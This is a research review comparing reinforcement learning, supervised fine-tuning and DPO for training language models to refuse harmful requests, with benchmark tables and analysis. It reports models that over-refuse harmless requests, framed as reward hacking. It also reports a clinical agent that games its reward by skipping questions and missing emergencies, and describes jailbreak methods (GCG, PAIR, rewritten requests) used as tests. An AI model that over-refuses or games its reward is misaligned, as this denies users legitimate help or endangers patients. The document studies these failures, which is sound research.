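Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples can have the same ideal result. Suppose a safe response scores 1 and an unsafe one 0. The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each safe response by $\exp(1/\beta)$ before rescaling, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of an unsafe response also approaches zero, while safe responses keep their relative frequencies. Sampling from the starting model and discarding every unsafe response gives the same distribution, and a developer could then fine-tune on the remaining responses.

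Lee and colleagues prove that this filtered distribution, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}$, is the closest one to the starting model that contains only accepted responses. If the starting model passes the filter with probability $\alpha$, any distribution $r$ over accepted responses satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}).$$

With $\alpha=0.25$, the first term is 1.39 for every method that removes all unsafe responses. The second term is zero for the model's own filtered responses and positive for anything else, including refusals copied from another model. A smaller change to the model should help it keep its other abilities, although Lee and colleagues caution that KL divergence alone doesn't determine performance.

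### Fine-tuning on another model's answers

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on reasoning models, using the prompts of STAR-1, a dataset of about 1,000 safety examples. SFT trained the models to imitate the dataset's responses, which came from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning used only the prompts, with REINFORCE++ as the algorithm and Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. The study also tested SFT on SafeChain, another dataset of DeepSeek-R1 responses, and a preference method called contrastive pivot optimization (CPO).

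Higher is better in every column below. AttaQ is a set of adversarial questions, and a reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1. The AIR-Bench score is the share of risky requests that the model refuses, according to GPT-4o. The last column averages accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5 |
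| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 52.7 |
| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5 |
| | CPO | 0.59 | 0.41 | 52.0 |
| | REINFORCE++ | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 64.7 |
| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1 |
| | CPO | 0.79 | 0.55 | 64.9 |
| | REINFORCE++ | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5 |

REINFORCE++ had the best safety scores on both the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B, but it beat SFT with the STAR-1 dataset by only 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. The choice of SFT dataset mattered far more. SFT with SafeChain left the DeepSeek model no safer and made Qwen3-8B much less safe.

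SafeChain reduced reasoning ability, as Jia and colleagues say SFT often does, but STAR-1 left the average reasoning score unchanged on one model and raised it slightly on the other. Much of REINFORCE++'s reasoning advantage on the DeepSeek model came from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where it scored 49.5% and STAR-1 scored 46.9%, a difference of less than one problem.

AIR-Bench doesn't penalise over-refusal, so some of the 0.07 lead could be due to over-refusal. The trained models still solved mathematics problems, so they don't refuse everything, but the reasoning results don't show how they treat harmless requests that sound dangerous.

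SFT on STAR-1 also worked much better on some models than on others. It raised the AttaQ score of the DeepSeek model by 0.39 but that of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score, but the DeepSeek model overtook it after training, so Granite still had room to improve. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1's responses suit models descended from DeepSeek-R1 because they resemble text those models already produce. To check this, they took the 60% of tokens in each STAR-1 response to which a model assigned the lowest probability and averaged their negative log-likelihood. The average was lower for the DeepSeek model, which fits their explanation, but other differences between the two models could also explain why SFT helped one more than the other.

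Results from Lee and colleagues support the explanation. They exchanged safety data between two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Training on the DeepSeek model's responses lowered the Qwen model's reasoning average by 22.6 percentage points. In their seven main comparisons, STAR-1 also beat their own method, ThinkSafe, on safety only once, on an 8B distillation of DeepSeek-R1. A shared origin isn't enough, though, because SafeChain also came from DeepSeek-R1 and did not improve the DeepSeek model's safety. Jia and colleagues attribute this to SafeChain's looser filtering.

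They also offer an explanation for why reinforcement learning preserves reasoning. They measured each model's entropy, or uncertainty, at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a chain of thought may change direction. On mathematics problems, entropy at these words fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1, but only to 3.00 after REINFORCE++. They conclude that SFT restricts the search for solutions. However, the SFT model did slightly better than the original model on the same mathematics test, so the lower entropy did not visibly hurt its performance there.

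### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) tested PPO alongside the preference methods DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, while ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and needs no reference model. They started with LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on general instructions and trained it further on a mixture of instruction and safety preferences. They also tested best-of-16 sampling with PPO's reward model.

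The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered harmfully at a sampling temperature of 1.0, first on held-out prompts from that dataset and then on two other datasets not used in training.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
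| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

All the trained models did fairly well on familiar prompts, but only PPO and DPO stayed below 20% on both unfamiliar sets. DPO never sampled from the policy during training, so its success is evidence against the idea that refusals generalise only if a model learns from its own responses.

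The SFT row is not a fair test of supervised refusal training because, as Janiak and colleagues acknowledge, the SFT model was trained only on general instructions, while the other methods also used safety data. The table shows the value of adding safety preferences, but it doesn't show how SFT on good refusals would have compared.

Best-of-16 and PPO used the same reward model, but on DataAdvisor the harmful response rate was 73.9% for best-of-16 and 2.0% for PPO. If the SFT model had a 91.3% chance of answering each prompt harmfully, all 16 samples would be harmful for only 23% of prompts. Either its safe responses were concentrated on a few prompts, or the reward model often scored a harmful response highest when a safe one was available. PPO started from the same SFT model but did much better, presumably because refusals it learned on some prompts carried over to others. It could also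 move further from the SFT model, since Janiak and colleagues allowed it a KL divergence of up to 6, while best-of-16 can reach at most about 1.8.

That limit was chosen because false refusals rose steeply when PPO moved further. Within it, PPO wrongly refused between 0.9% and 5.2% of harmless prompts, and DPO between 0.4% and 2.2%. These prompts were ordinary instructions, which are easier to distinguish from harmful requests than XSTest prompts are. The rates also depend on the judge, Llama-3.1-70B. In the combinations checked, it agreed with GPT-4o on false refusals almost every time, but with the smaller GPT-4o-mini only about half the time.

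PPO and DPO produced different kinds of refusal. On DataAdvisor, the judge rated 74.7% of DPO's responses and 32.8% of PPO's at least as good as the reference answers at offering safe alternatives or guidance. DPO's responses to ordinary prompts were also wordier. A developer might therefore prefer DPO for a service that should redirect people who ask for something harmful, and PPO where short answers matter more.

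DPO's strong result doesn't carry over to every model. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2, leaving out PPO, the model trained with DPO responded harmfully to 42.4% of BeaverTails prompts and 42.1% of DataAdvisor prompts, compared with 16.9% and 15.8% for the model trained with KTO.

### How DPO can miss the opening of a response

One weakness of DPO is that it compares whole responses, although the first few tokens often determine whether the model complies. The loss adds up the change in log-probability over all tokens, so DPO can lower the total for a long harmful answer without changing the opening much.

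Suppose training lowers the log-probability of each token in a 300-token harmful answer by 0.05 and leaves a 20-token refusal unchanged. At $\beta=0.1$, the gap between the two implicit rewards grows to 1.5, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.201. But the model is only about 5% less likely to write the first token of the harmful answer. If DPO used only the first 20 tokens of each response, the same change would produce a gap of 0.1 and leave the loss at 0.644, so training would keep making the harmful opening less likely relative to the refusal.

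In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then applies the usual loss. They trained two models on PKU-SafeRLHF, treating the safer response as preferred, and tested them on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. The share of responses that Llama Guard 3 rated safe rose from 45.2% to 82.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% on Llama-3-8B.

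The safety test contained no harmless prompts, so some of the gain may have come from over-refusal. Even so, changing only the data raised one model's score by 36.9 points, and the two models' scores differed by 33.1 points with standard DPO. When a study reports that DPO beat or lost to reinforcement learning, the result may therefore reflect the details of the DPO run as much as the method itself.

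Truncation can also remove the part of a response that made it better. In a test on general instructions, Xiao and colleagues found that POET lowered quality by 2.8 points in the setting where truncation most often reversed which response was better. Truncation suits refusals because the difference between the responses usually appears at the start. A response that begins with a warning and then gives harmful instructions would be harder to handle.

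### Refusing everything as reward hacking

A policy trained on a learned reward may learn that one vague refusal gets an acceptable score on almost any prompt. If it gives this refusal to harmless requests too, it has raised its reward without learning to recognise harm, which is a form of reward hacking. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) report this behaviour in *f-GRPO & Beyond*. When asked how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint, their GRPO-trained 1.5B model replied that it could not support anything that violates human rights.

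GRPO calculates advantages by comparing responses within a group, which could make over-refusal hard to undo. Early in training, a base model's attempts to help may be so clumsy that the reward model scores a fluent refusal higher. GRPO then reinforces refusing. Once every response in the group is nearly the same refusal, GRPO has no helpful answer to reinforce, and only the KL penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

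Haldar and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 base models, which have had no instruction or safety training, and used an older, small reward model built on DeBERTa. They compared GRPO with preference methods and with their own variant, f-GRPO, which treats above-average responses as samples of good behaviour and below-average ones as samples of bad behaviour, then trains the policy to separate the two groups. A third option mixes this with a loss on preference pairs:

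$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hybrid}}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{preference}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-}\mathrm{GRPO}},\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

The table shows results for the 7B model, in percent. Lower is better for the two attack columns. GCG attacks add an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and SALAD is a broad safety benchmark. IFEval tests whether a model follows simple instructions, and higher is better. The last three rows use the Pearson divergence version of the new losses, which is one of six.

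| Training | GCG attack success | SALAD attack success | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 78.9 | 54.8 |
| GRPO | 62.2 | 66.5 | 46.8 |
| f-GRPO | 1.5 | 17.0 | 43.5 |
| Preference loss only | 0.0 | 16.2 | 55.3 |
| Hybrid | 0.0 | 14.7 | 55.2 |

GRPO scored lower than DPO on average robustness (32.1 versus 37.5), but that average also includes how well the model classifies toxic text and how far apart its internal representations of safe and harmful prompts are. On attack success alone, DPO did better against GCG and GRPO did better on SALAD.

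These figures also fit poorly with the claim that GRPO learned to refuse everything, since a model that did so would have an attack success rate near zero. On the 1.5B model, the one that refused the recycling question, GRPO's average robustness of 12.3 implies that attacks succeeded at least 75% of the time on average. The model may have refused some harmless prompts while complying with many harmful ones, or the attack measure may have missed some refusals. The recycling example shows that over-refusal occurred, but not how common it was. The f-GRPO row looks more like general over-refusal, because attacks rarely succeeded and instruction following was poor.

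Adding preference data raised f-GRPO's IFEval score by nearly 12 points without making attacks more successful. A plausible reason is that pairs with a helpful preferred answer keep training the model to help, even when the reward model would accept a refusal. But in this version, the preference loss did just as well without reinforcement learning. The benefit of adding reinforcement learning to preference data was inconsistent across all six versions. The hybrid had higher average robustness than the preference loss alone in four versions on the 7B model and in two on the 1.5B model.

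### Training on the model's own refusals

ThinkSafe uses neither responses from another model nor repeated sampling during training. Before each harmful prompt, Lee and colleagues add an instruction telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They keep the responses that Llama-Guard-3 accepts and fine-tune the model to give them to the original prompts, without the instruction. For harmless prompts, they use the model's normal responses, filtered in the same way.

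The comparison with GRPO used Qwen3-0.6B and two H100 processors. Safety error is the average of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate, the same measure that Chen and colleagues report, and lower is better. The hours for the ThinkSafe methods include the time spent generating the data.

| Method | Safety error (%) | Reasoning average (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
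| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe reduced the safety error more than GRPO did, in about a seventh of the time. Its average reasoning score fell by one point. When Lee and colleagues replaced the loss on harmless responses with a KL term that kept the model close to its original behaviour, the score instead rose slightly above its starting level. The comparison covers only one very small model, but Chen and colleagues' results on larger Qwen3 models support the same conclusion.

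The last row helps to explain the gap. In on-policy self-distillation, the model answers each prompt without the refusal instruction, and a frozen copy that has been given the instruction provides a target for each token. Like GRPO, this method trains on fresh responses, but it reached nearly the same safety error as ThinkSafe, so sampling during training probably didn't cause GRPO's weaker result. GRPO lacked the signal that the other methods had from a model already instructed to refuse.

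Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the instruction. On Qwen3-8B, safety error rose slightly, from 19.6% to 21.3%, while ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5%. But their filter was unusually strict, keeping a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of being kept, so the filtered data were mostly prompts that the model already handled well. Keeping any safe response would have retained 97% of such prompts and might have worked much better.

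ThinkSafe works only if the model can refuse when told to. Lee and colleagues say this may not hold for base models without earlier safety training. They also used Llama-Guard-3 to filter the training data and to judge harm in the tests, so models trained with ThinkSafe may have learned that classifier's errors. GRPO's reward also came from a safety classifier, so the comparison between the two methods is less uneven than it first appears.

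### Why the findings differ

GRPO beat fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers in *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), which tested both methods on counting problems that a program could check, using Qwen3-4B-Base. The answers for fine-tuning were sampled once from the starting model. Fine-tuning used the best settings from 27 trial runs, while GRPO used a single recipe. Each method trained on three sets of prompts, with three random seeds for each. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher than fine-tuning, which barely improved on the starting model's 67.3%.

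Fine-tuning had few examples from the problems that mattered most. When 34 of the 100 training prompts were hard, they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. Three rounds of sampling again from the improved model recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. ThinkSafe's instruction solves this shortage by producing refusals even on prompts where the model would normally comply. No similar instruction exists for a counting problem that the model can't solve. This would explain why filtered fine-tuning beat GRPO on refusals and lost to it on counting.

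The reward also differed. Chaudhry used a program that couldn't mistake a fluent wrong answer for a correct one, as a learned reward model can. Jia and colleagues used a much newer and larger reward model than Haldar and colleagues did, and they started from reasoning models that could already follow instructions. A base model has to learn to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones at the same time, so a flawed reward can more easily train it to refuse both.

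Each study's safety measure may have hidden the same failure. Haldar and colleagues appear to have trained with the same reward model that scores AttaQ responses. If that model scores vague refusals highly, as their account suggests, then such refusals would also raise a model's AttaQ score. A test of over-refusal such as XSTest would make the safety results in *Beyond SFT* more convincing.

None of these studies compared GRPO with PPO or REINFORCE++ under the same conditions. GRPO's two poor results came from a weak reward model in one case and a 0.6B model in the other, so they don't show that PPO or REINFORCE++ would have done better there. The good result for PPO also doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, since DPO did about as well with the same preference data and no reward model.

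## Ablations of supervised warm-up and the order of training stages

Developers who combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning usually run a short supervised warm-up before PPO or GRPO, although some researchers reverse the order or teach safety much earlier. A few studies that changed or removed one stage suggest that warm-up helps GRPO early in training, but they offer much less evidence that it makes the final model safer. One found that a heavier warm-up worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal.

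### What "stable" training means

Researchers often say that warm-up stabilises reinforcement learning. They may mean that the reward rises without collapsing, that runs with different random seeds give similar results, or that the model's behaviour stays safe as training continues.

A run can look stable by one of these standards and still go wrong. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried running GRPO on harmful prompts alone, with a reward for safe answers. The reward quickly reached its ceiling and stayed there, but the responses became much shorter and the model began refusing harmless requests too. The reward alone would not have shown these problems, and neither would agreement between seeds if every seed had ended the same way.

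### Why warm-up can be too weak or too strong

With binary scores, GRPO learns which answers are safe only from groups that contain both safe and unsafe answers, so the amount of warm-up matters. If the model has a 1% chance of giving a safe answer, only 8% of groups of eight are mixed in this way. That share rises to 83% if warm-up raises the chance to 20%, but falls back to 8% if warm-up raises it to 99%.

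That fall does no damage on a prompt the model should refuse, but heavy training on refusals can also make the model refuse a harmless request 99% of the time. At that rate, 92% of the groups for the harmless request contain no helpful answer, so the mistake will be hard to undo with GRPO.

Warm-up can also teach the answer format. Kim and colleagues gave a response no reward unless it marked where its reasoning began and ended, and their starting model had not been trained in that format. If such a model used the markers correctly in 1% of its responses, 92% of groups of eight would contain no correctly formatted response, and every response in those groups would score 0, however safe. A survey of agents that search the web, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), likewise describes a small supervised stage as a way to teach formats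 and reduce variance early in training.

Warm-up has a third effect through the KL penalty, since the reference model is usually the model after warm-up. Suppose a refusal scores 1, a harmful answer scores 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The ideal policy refuses a prompt 7% of the time if the reference model refuses it 1% of the time, but 65% of the time if the reference model does so 20% of the time. The reference model matters much less when the penalty is light.

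Training on a fixed set of examples makes a model's responses more alike, so the model is less likely to find a better way to respond during GRPO.

### How much warm-up to use

Kim and colleagues tested this last effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that doesn't write out its reasoning by default. For the warm-up data, they used DeepSeek-R1 to generate four responses to each of 1,000 harmful prompts, then removed those with empty reasoning, which left about 3,600 examples. The warm-up was meant to give the model reasoning habits that GRPO could build on. The examples didn't have to be perfectly safe, since GRPO would reward safety later.

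The light warm-up made three passes over the data with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, and the heavy version made six passes at $10^{-4}$. The GRPO stage used groups of eight and 2,000 prompts, and the share of harmful prompts ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. Models trained with more harmful prompts resisted more attacks but also refused more harmless requests.

The light warm-up led to a better curve after GRPO, with a wider range of trade-offs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to more varied responses on harmless prompts, which helped GRPO find helpful answers. The light warm-up had made the model only slightly safer, but had sharply reduced its refusals of harmless prompts. So in this experiment, the light warm-up seems to have helped mainly by leaving the model free to learn helpfulness, and GRPO produced most of the safety gain.

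The test changed both the learning rate and the number of passes, so it doesn't show which caused the damage. It also compared final models, so it is better evidence of how much warm-up to use than of whether warm-up makes training stable. The best amount of warm-up for a 1.5B model learning to reason for the first time may be too much for a larger model that already reasons well.

The team also tested whether GRPO was worth adding after the warm-up by comparing it with a second round of SFT, using the same lightly trained model and the same prompts. The SFT data contained eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt, to match the number of rollouts in GRPO. The table shows results, in percentages, for models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In a PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit on attempts.

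| Attack | Measure | GRPO after warm-up | More SFT after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Responses that finished their reasoning | 99.89 | 94.79 |
| PAIR | Attacks resisted, among those responses | 94.45 | 72.97 |
| GCG | Responses that finished their reasoning | 68.65 | 91.85 |
| GCG | Attacks resisted, among those responses | 92.79 | 82.73 |

GRPO produced much safer answers under both attacks. However, GCG disrupted the reasoning format in 31% of the GRPO model's responses and only 8% of the SFT model's. More SFT seems to have made the format more robust, at least against this attack. The result supports GRPO over SFT on another model's answers, but it doesn't show that GRPO would beat SFT on the model's own filtered refusals. In the ThinkSafe experiments, that kind of SFT did better than GRPO.

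### Training with and without warm-up

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models using GRPO with several separate safety rewards. Training begins with a warm-up stage of SFT on 100 harmful prompts, for which a stronger model has written a safety analysis, a refusal and some safe alternatives. In one experiment, Sun, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with and without this warm-up and recorded the training reward at three points.

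| Training step | Reward with warm-up | Reward without warm-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.748 | 0.422 | 0.326 |
| 60 | 0.753 | 0.633 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 0.887 | 0.719 | 0.168 |

The model with warm-up was ahead at every checkpoint, but its lead narrowed between steps 20 and 100, as its reward rose by 0.139 and that of the model without warm-up rose by 0.297. The team's runs could last up to 160 steps, so the gap might have narrowed further after step 100 or stopped narrowing.

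A higher reward doesn't mean more stable training. The reward rose from each checkpoint to the next in both runs, so neither shows any sign of collapse, although three checkpoints could miss a dip in between. Sun and colleagues report no repeat runs with other seeds. They also give no final safety scores for the model trained without warm-up, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it ended up less safe.

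The reward may also exaggerate the benefit of warm-up. It includes one score for identifying the risks of a request in the reasoning and another for offering safe alternatives, and the warm-up examples had already taught the model to do both. The choice of prompts could have added to the advantage. Sun and colleagues selected prompts that were moderately difficult for the model after warm-up. If they used the same prompts for both runs, many would have been too hard for the model without warm-up.

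The test also used the 1.5B model, on which warm-up had the largest effect. Before GRPO, SFT raised the share of StrongREJECT prompts that this model handled safely from 33% to 89%. SFT raised the share only from 52% to 57% for the 7B model and from 77% to 77.3% for the 14B model, yet the full method brought them to 99% and 100%. GRPO can therefore be very successful even after a warm-up that barely changes a model's safety. The warm-up may still have taught the larger models a useful format, or they may not have needed it.

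The warm-up nearly tripled the 1.5B model's rate of safe answers, which is hard to reconcile with the listed settings. One pass over 100 examples with a batch size of 128 is a single update, and the listed learning rate is only $10^{-6}$. The description of the warm-up may therefore contain a mistake.

Choosing better prompts is another way to get more mixed groups. Sun and colleagues discarded the easiest 10% of prompts and, from the rest, sampled those near the average difficulty most often. The reward converged with this selection but not with randomly chosen prompts, which suggests that prompt difficulty can matter even after warm-up.

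Other studies compare final scores, with mixed results. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, adding SFT before GRPO lowered the average safety error by about three points, but the figures probably contain mistakes. For the GSPR safety classifier, warm-up helped GRPO much more with harm categories than with safe-or-unsafe verdicts. This is probably because the warm-up examples taught the category system, which a model is unlikely to discover by trial and error.

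In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026), a customer-support agent did slightly better without supervised warm-up. A judge flagged unsupported claims or broken rules in 8.6% of its text answers after GRPO alone, and in 9.4% after SFT followed by GRPO. With GRPO alone, the agent also gave text answers more often (88.9% of cases compared with 77.0%). The two runs may have used different rewards, and the task did not involve refusing harmful requests. Still, the result shows that a capable 27B model can learn well from GRPO without a supervised stage.

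### Warm-up before PPO

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues varied the warm-up for PPO, so their results don't show how much PPO depends on it. PPO can learn without mixed groups, but the model has to sample some refusals for PPO to reinforce. If warm-up raised the refusal rate from 1% to 20%, PPO would have about 200 refusals in every 1,000 responses instead of ten. But heavy SFT could limit PPO by making the responses too similar, since PPO can only reinforce what the model samples.

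PPO can succeed without a warm-up on refusals if the starting model is already fairly safe. It did so in experiments by Janiak and colleagues, whose starting model safely answered about 80% of the held-out prompts from the training dataset. Their result doesn't show what PPO would do with a model that almost always complies with harmful requests.

Sun and colleagues trained models with ordinary PPO and GRPO, using a single safety reward, as baselines for their method. GRPO's average across eight safety scores was 1.2 points higher than PPO's on the 1.5B model, 4.9 points lower on the 7B model, and 6.2 points higher on the 14B model. Most of the gap on the 14B model came from a benchmark that checks whether the reasoning recognises the risk, where GRPO scored 40.88% and PPO 12.25%. These results add to the evidence that neither algorithm consistently produces safer models, but they don't separate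 the effect of the algorithm from the effect of warm-up.

### GRPO before SFT

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put GRPO first. It started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused plain harmful requests, and trained a second model to rewrite those requests to get past its refusals. GRPO then trained the Llama model on about 800 plain requests and 800 successful rewrites. A response that complied scored 0, while a refusal scored between 0.55 and 1, depending on how well it explained the reason for refusing and redirected the user.

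After this stage, the model refused 48% of the rewrites, up from 0%. The starting rate was 0% because the team had chosen only rewrites that the original model complied with. If the model would have refused some of them on a second attempt, part of the rise came from this selection rather than training. Even so, the result suggests that GRPO can teach refusals on prompts where they are initially very rare, if the model can already refuse similar requests. What it learned on the few prompts with mixed groups may have carried over to the rest.

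The second stage made the refusals more consistent. Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled several responses to each rewrite at a high temperature and kept the best refusal. If the model never refused, another model wrote the refusal. They then fine-tuned the model on these refusals, along with refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary requests. GRPO therefore helps create the training examples for SFT.

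They argue that SFT was necessary because GRPO gets almost no signal when a model nearly always refuses or nearly always complies. This explains the difficulty with rewrites at the start of training better than it explains the later part. If the model had a 48% chance of refusing each rewrite, 99% of groups of eight responses would have included both refusals and compliance, and GRPO could have kept improving the model. The argument works for later training only if the 48% was an average across some rewrites that the model nearly always refused and others that it nearly always complied with. The argument also doesn't fit the plain requests, because their refusals received different quality scores, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even small differences into full-sized advantages.

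The finished model's average StrongREJECT score, where lower is better, fell from 0.479 to 0.272 on five kinds of attack absent from its training. This 43.2% reduction came from training on the rewriting model's prompts. Training on prompts from PAIR, with the stages in the same order, reduced the score by 28.6%.

However, the model complied with only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and with 8% of those set in a harmless context such as a game or a story. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It refused none of 100 ordinary prompts from the Alpaca dataset, but that dataset had also supplied the helpful examples for SFT. The GRPO stage used no harmless prompts, which may have contributed to the over-refusal.

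These results compare the original model with the finished one, so they support the procedure as a whole but don't show that the order of the stages mattered. A direct test would run the same two stages in both orders, with the same prompts, and add a version with SFT alone. ThinkSafe used no GRPO stage, and its results suggest that SFT alone might produce much of the improvement.

### Teaching safety before post-training

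Safety training can also begin before the model has learned to act as an assistant. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning. They used 185,000 prompts, some about safety and others about general tasks such as mathematics. For each prompt, the base model wrote a structured document covering the user's goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of an answer. It then wrote its reasoning and a response. A judge removed poor examples, and the model trained on the rest, about 200 million tokens, by next-token prediction.

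The table shows the effect before any further training. Harm is the average attack success rate, and capability is the average score on general benchmarks, both in percent.

| Model | Harm before | Harm after | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1 | 6.6 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 4.9 | 70.3 | 77.1 |

The size of the capability gains suggests that the models learned more than safety. Much of the mid-training data consisted of prompts and answers in the model's chat format, so part of the gain on the smaller models may have come from learning how to answer questions. In that sense, mid-training resembles a very large warm-up, and comparing it with a base model without this training makes it look especially good.

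Zhao and colleagues then ran GRPO with and without safety prompts and rewards. With them, models that had mid-training reached a better combination of safety and capability than models without it, and kept that advantage after GRPO converged. When GRPO used only general prompts, the mid-trained models kept much of their safety, while the base models ended up substantially less safe than they had with safety prompts and rewards. This experiment tests whether safe behaviour persists, which neither the light-versus-heavy test nor the SAVeR² reward comparison does.

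A strong warm-up isn't harmful in itself. Mid-training left the Qwen models answering more than 90% of harmful prompts safely, so many of their groups would have contained only safe responses, but GRPO still converged to better results from that starting point. The heavy warm-up that hurt the 1.5B model in Kim and colleagues' experiment used only harmful prompts, whereas mid-training mixed safety with general tasks, which may have protected the model's ability to give varied and helpful answers.

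### When GRPO erodes what SFT taught

GRPO can undo careful behaviour learned in a supervised warm-up. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a four-billion-parameter medical model on simulated patients. The model had to decide which questions to ask, when to stop and what treatment to recommend. The reward was based on the final decision, with a penalty for each question. In one experiment, a supervised warm-up first taught the model to gather information carefully. GRPO then raised the average reward by cutting the number of questions, but the model did worse on high-risk cases.

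Suppose each question lowers the reward by 0.05 points, and 2% of patients have an emergency that the model will detect only if it asks two extra questions. Missing an emergency lowers the reward by 1 point. Dropping the two questions gains 0.10 points per patient and loses 0.02 on average, so the average reward rises by 0.08 while the model misses all of these emergencies. The reward curve would look stable even as the model stopped asking the extra questions.

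Murphy and Saenz also ran GRPO three times on a diagnostic task to check consistency across seeds. With a reward based only on the outcome, performance on high-risk cases collapsed in at least one seed. It did not collapse in any seed when they also rewarded questions that reduced the model's uncertainty. But the test set contained only two high-risk cases, so a single case could change the result dramatically.

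In another experiment, the supervised data lacked examples of the right action for a rare, high-risk situation. GRPO didn't reliably teach the model that action, even though the model could still sample it. The mixed-group calculation would predict this for a behaviour that the model seldom tries. The result implies that a warm-up for refusal training should cover rare kinds of harm, because GRPO alone may not discover the right response to them.

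Asking patients questions is a different task from refusing harmful requests, and the reward in this study explicitly penalised caution. The mid-training experiments used GRPO on general prompts, which contain no harmful requests, so the model received no direct reward for answering them. Refusals are probably at greater risk when the reward in a later stage discourages caution, for example by penalising long reasoning or rewarding helpfulness on borderline requests.

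## Studies of rewards and constraints that balance refusal and helpfulness

A model rewarded only for safety can learn to refuse harmless requests, and penalising caution can make it stop refusing harmful ones. Changing the reward can therefore replace one error with the other even if the algorithm stays the same, so a fair comparison of PPO and GRPO has to use the same reward for both.

### One algorithm, seven weights

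Dai and colleagues showed this with PPO. They combined a helpfulness reward $R$ and a harm cost $C$ into one score,

$$R_\nu(y,x)=R(y,x)-\nu\,C(y,x),$$

and trained Alpaca-7B with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite.

Suppose a full answer to a harmful request has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −4. The refusal gets the higher combined score only if $\nu$, the weight on cost, is above 0.5. On a harmless request, suppose a useful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, while a needless refusal again has a reward of −1 and a cost of −4. The refusal then scores higher if $\nu$ is above 2. Only weights between 0.5 and 2 rank the responses correctly on both prompts. Outside that range, PPO and GRPO would both train the model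 to behave wrongly on one of them.

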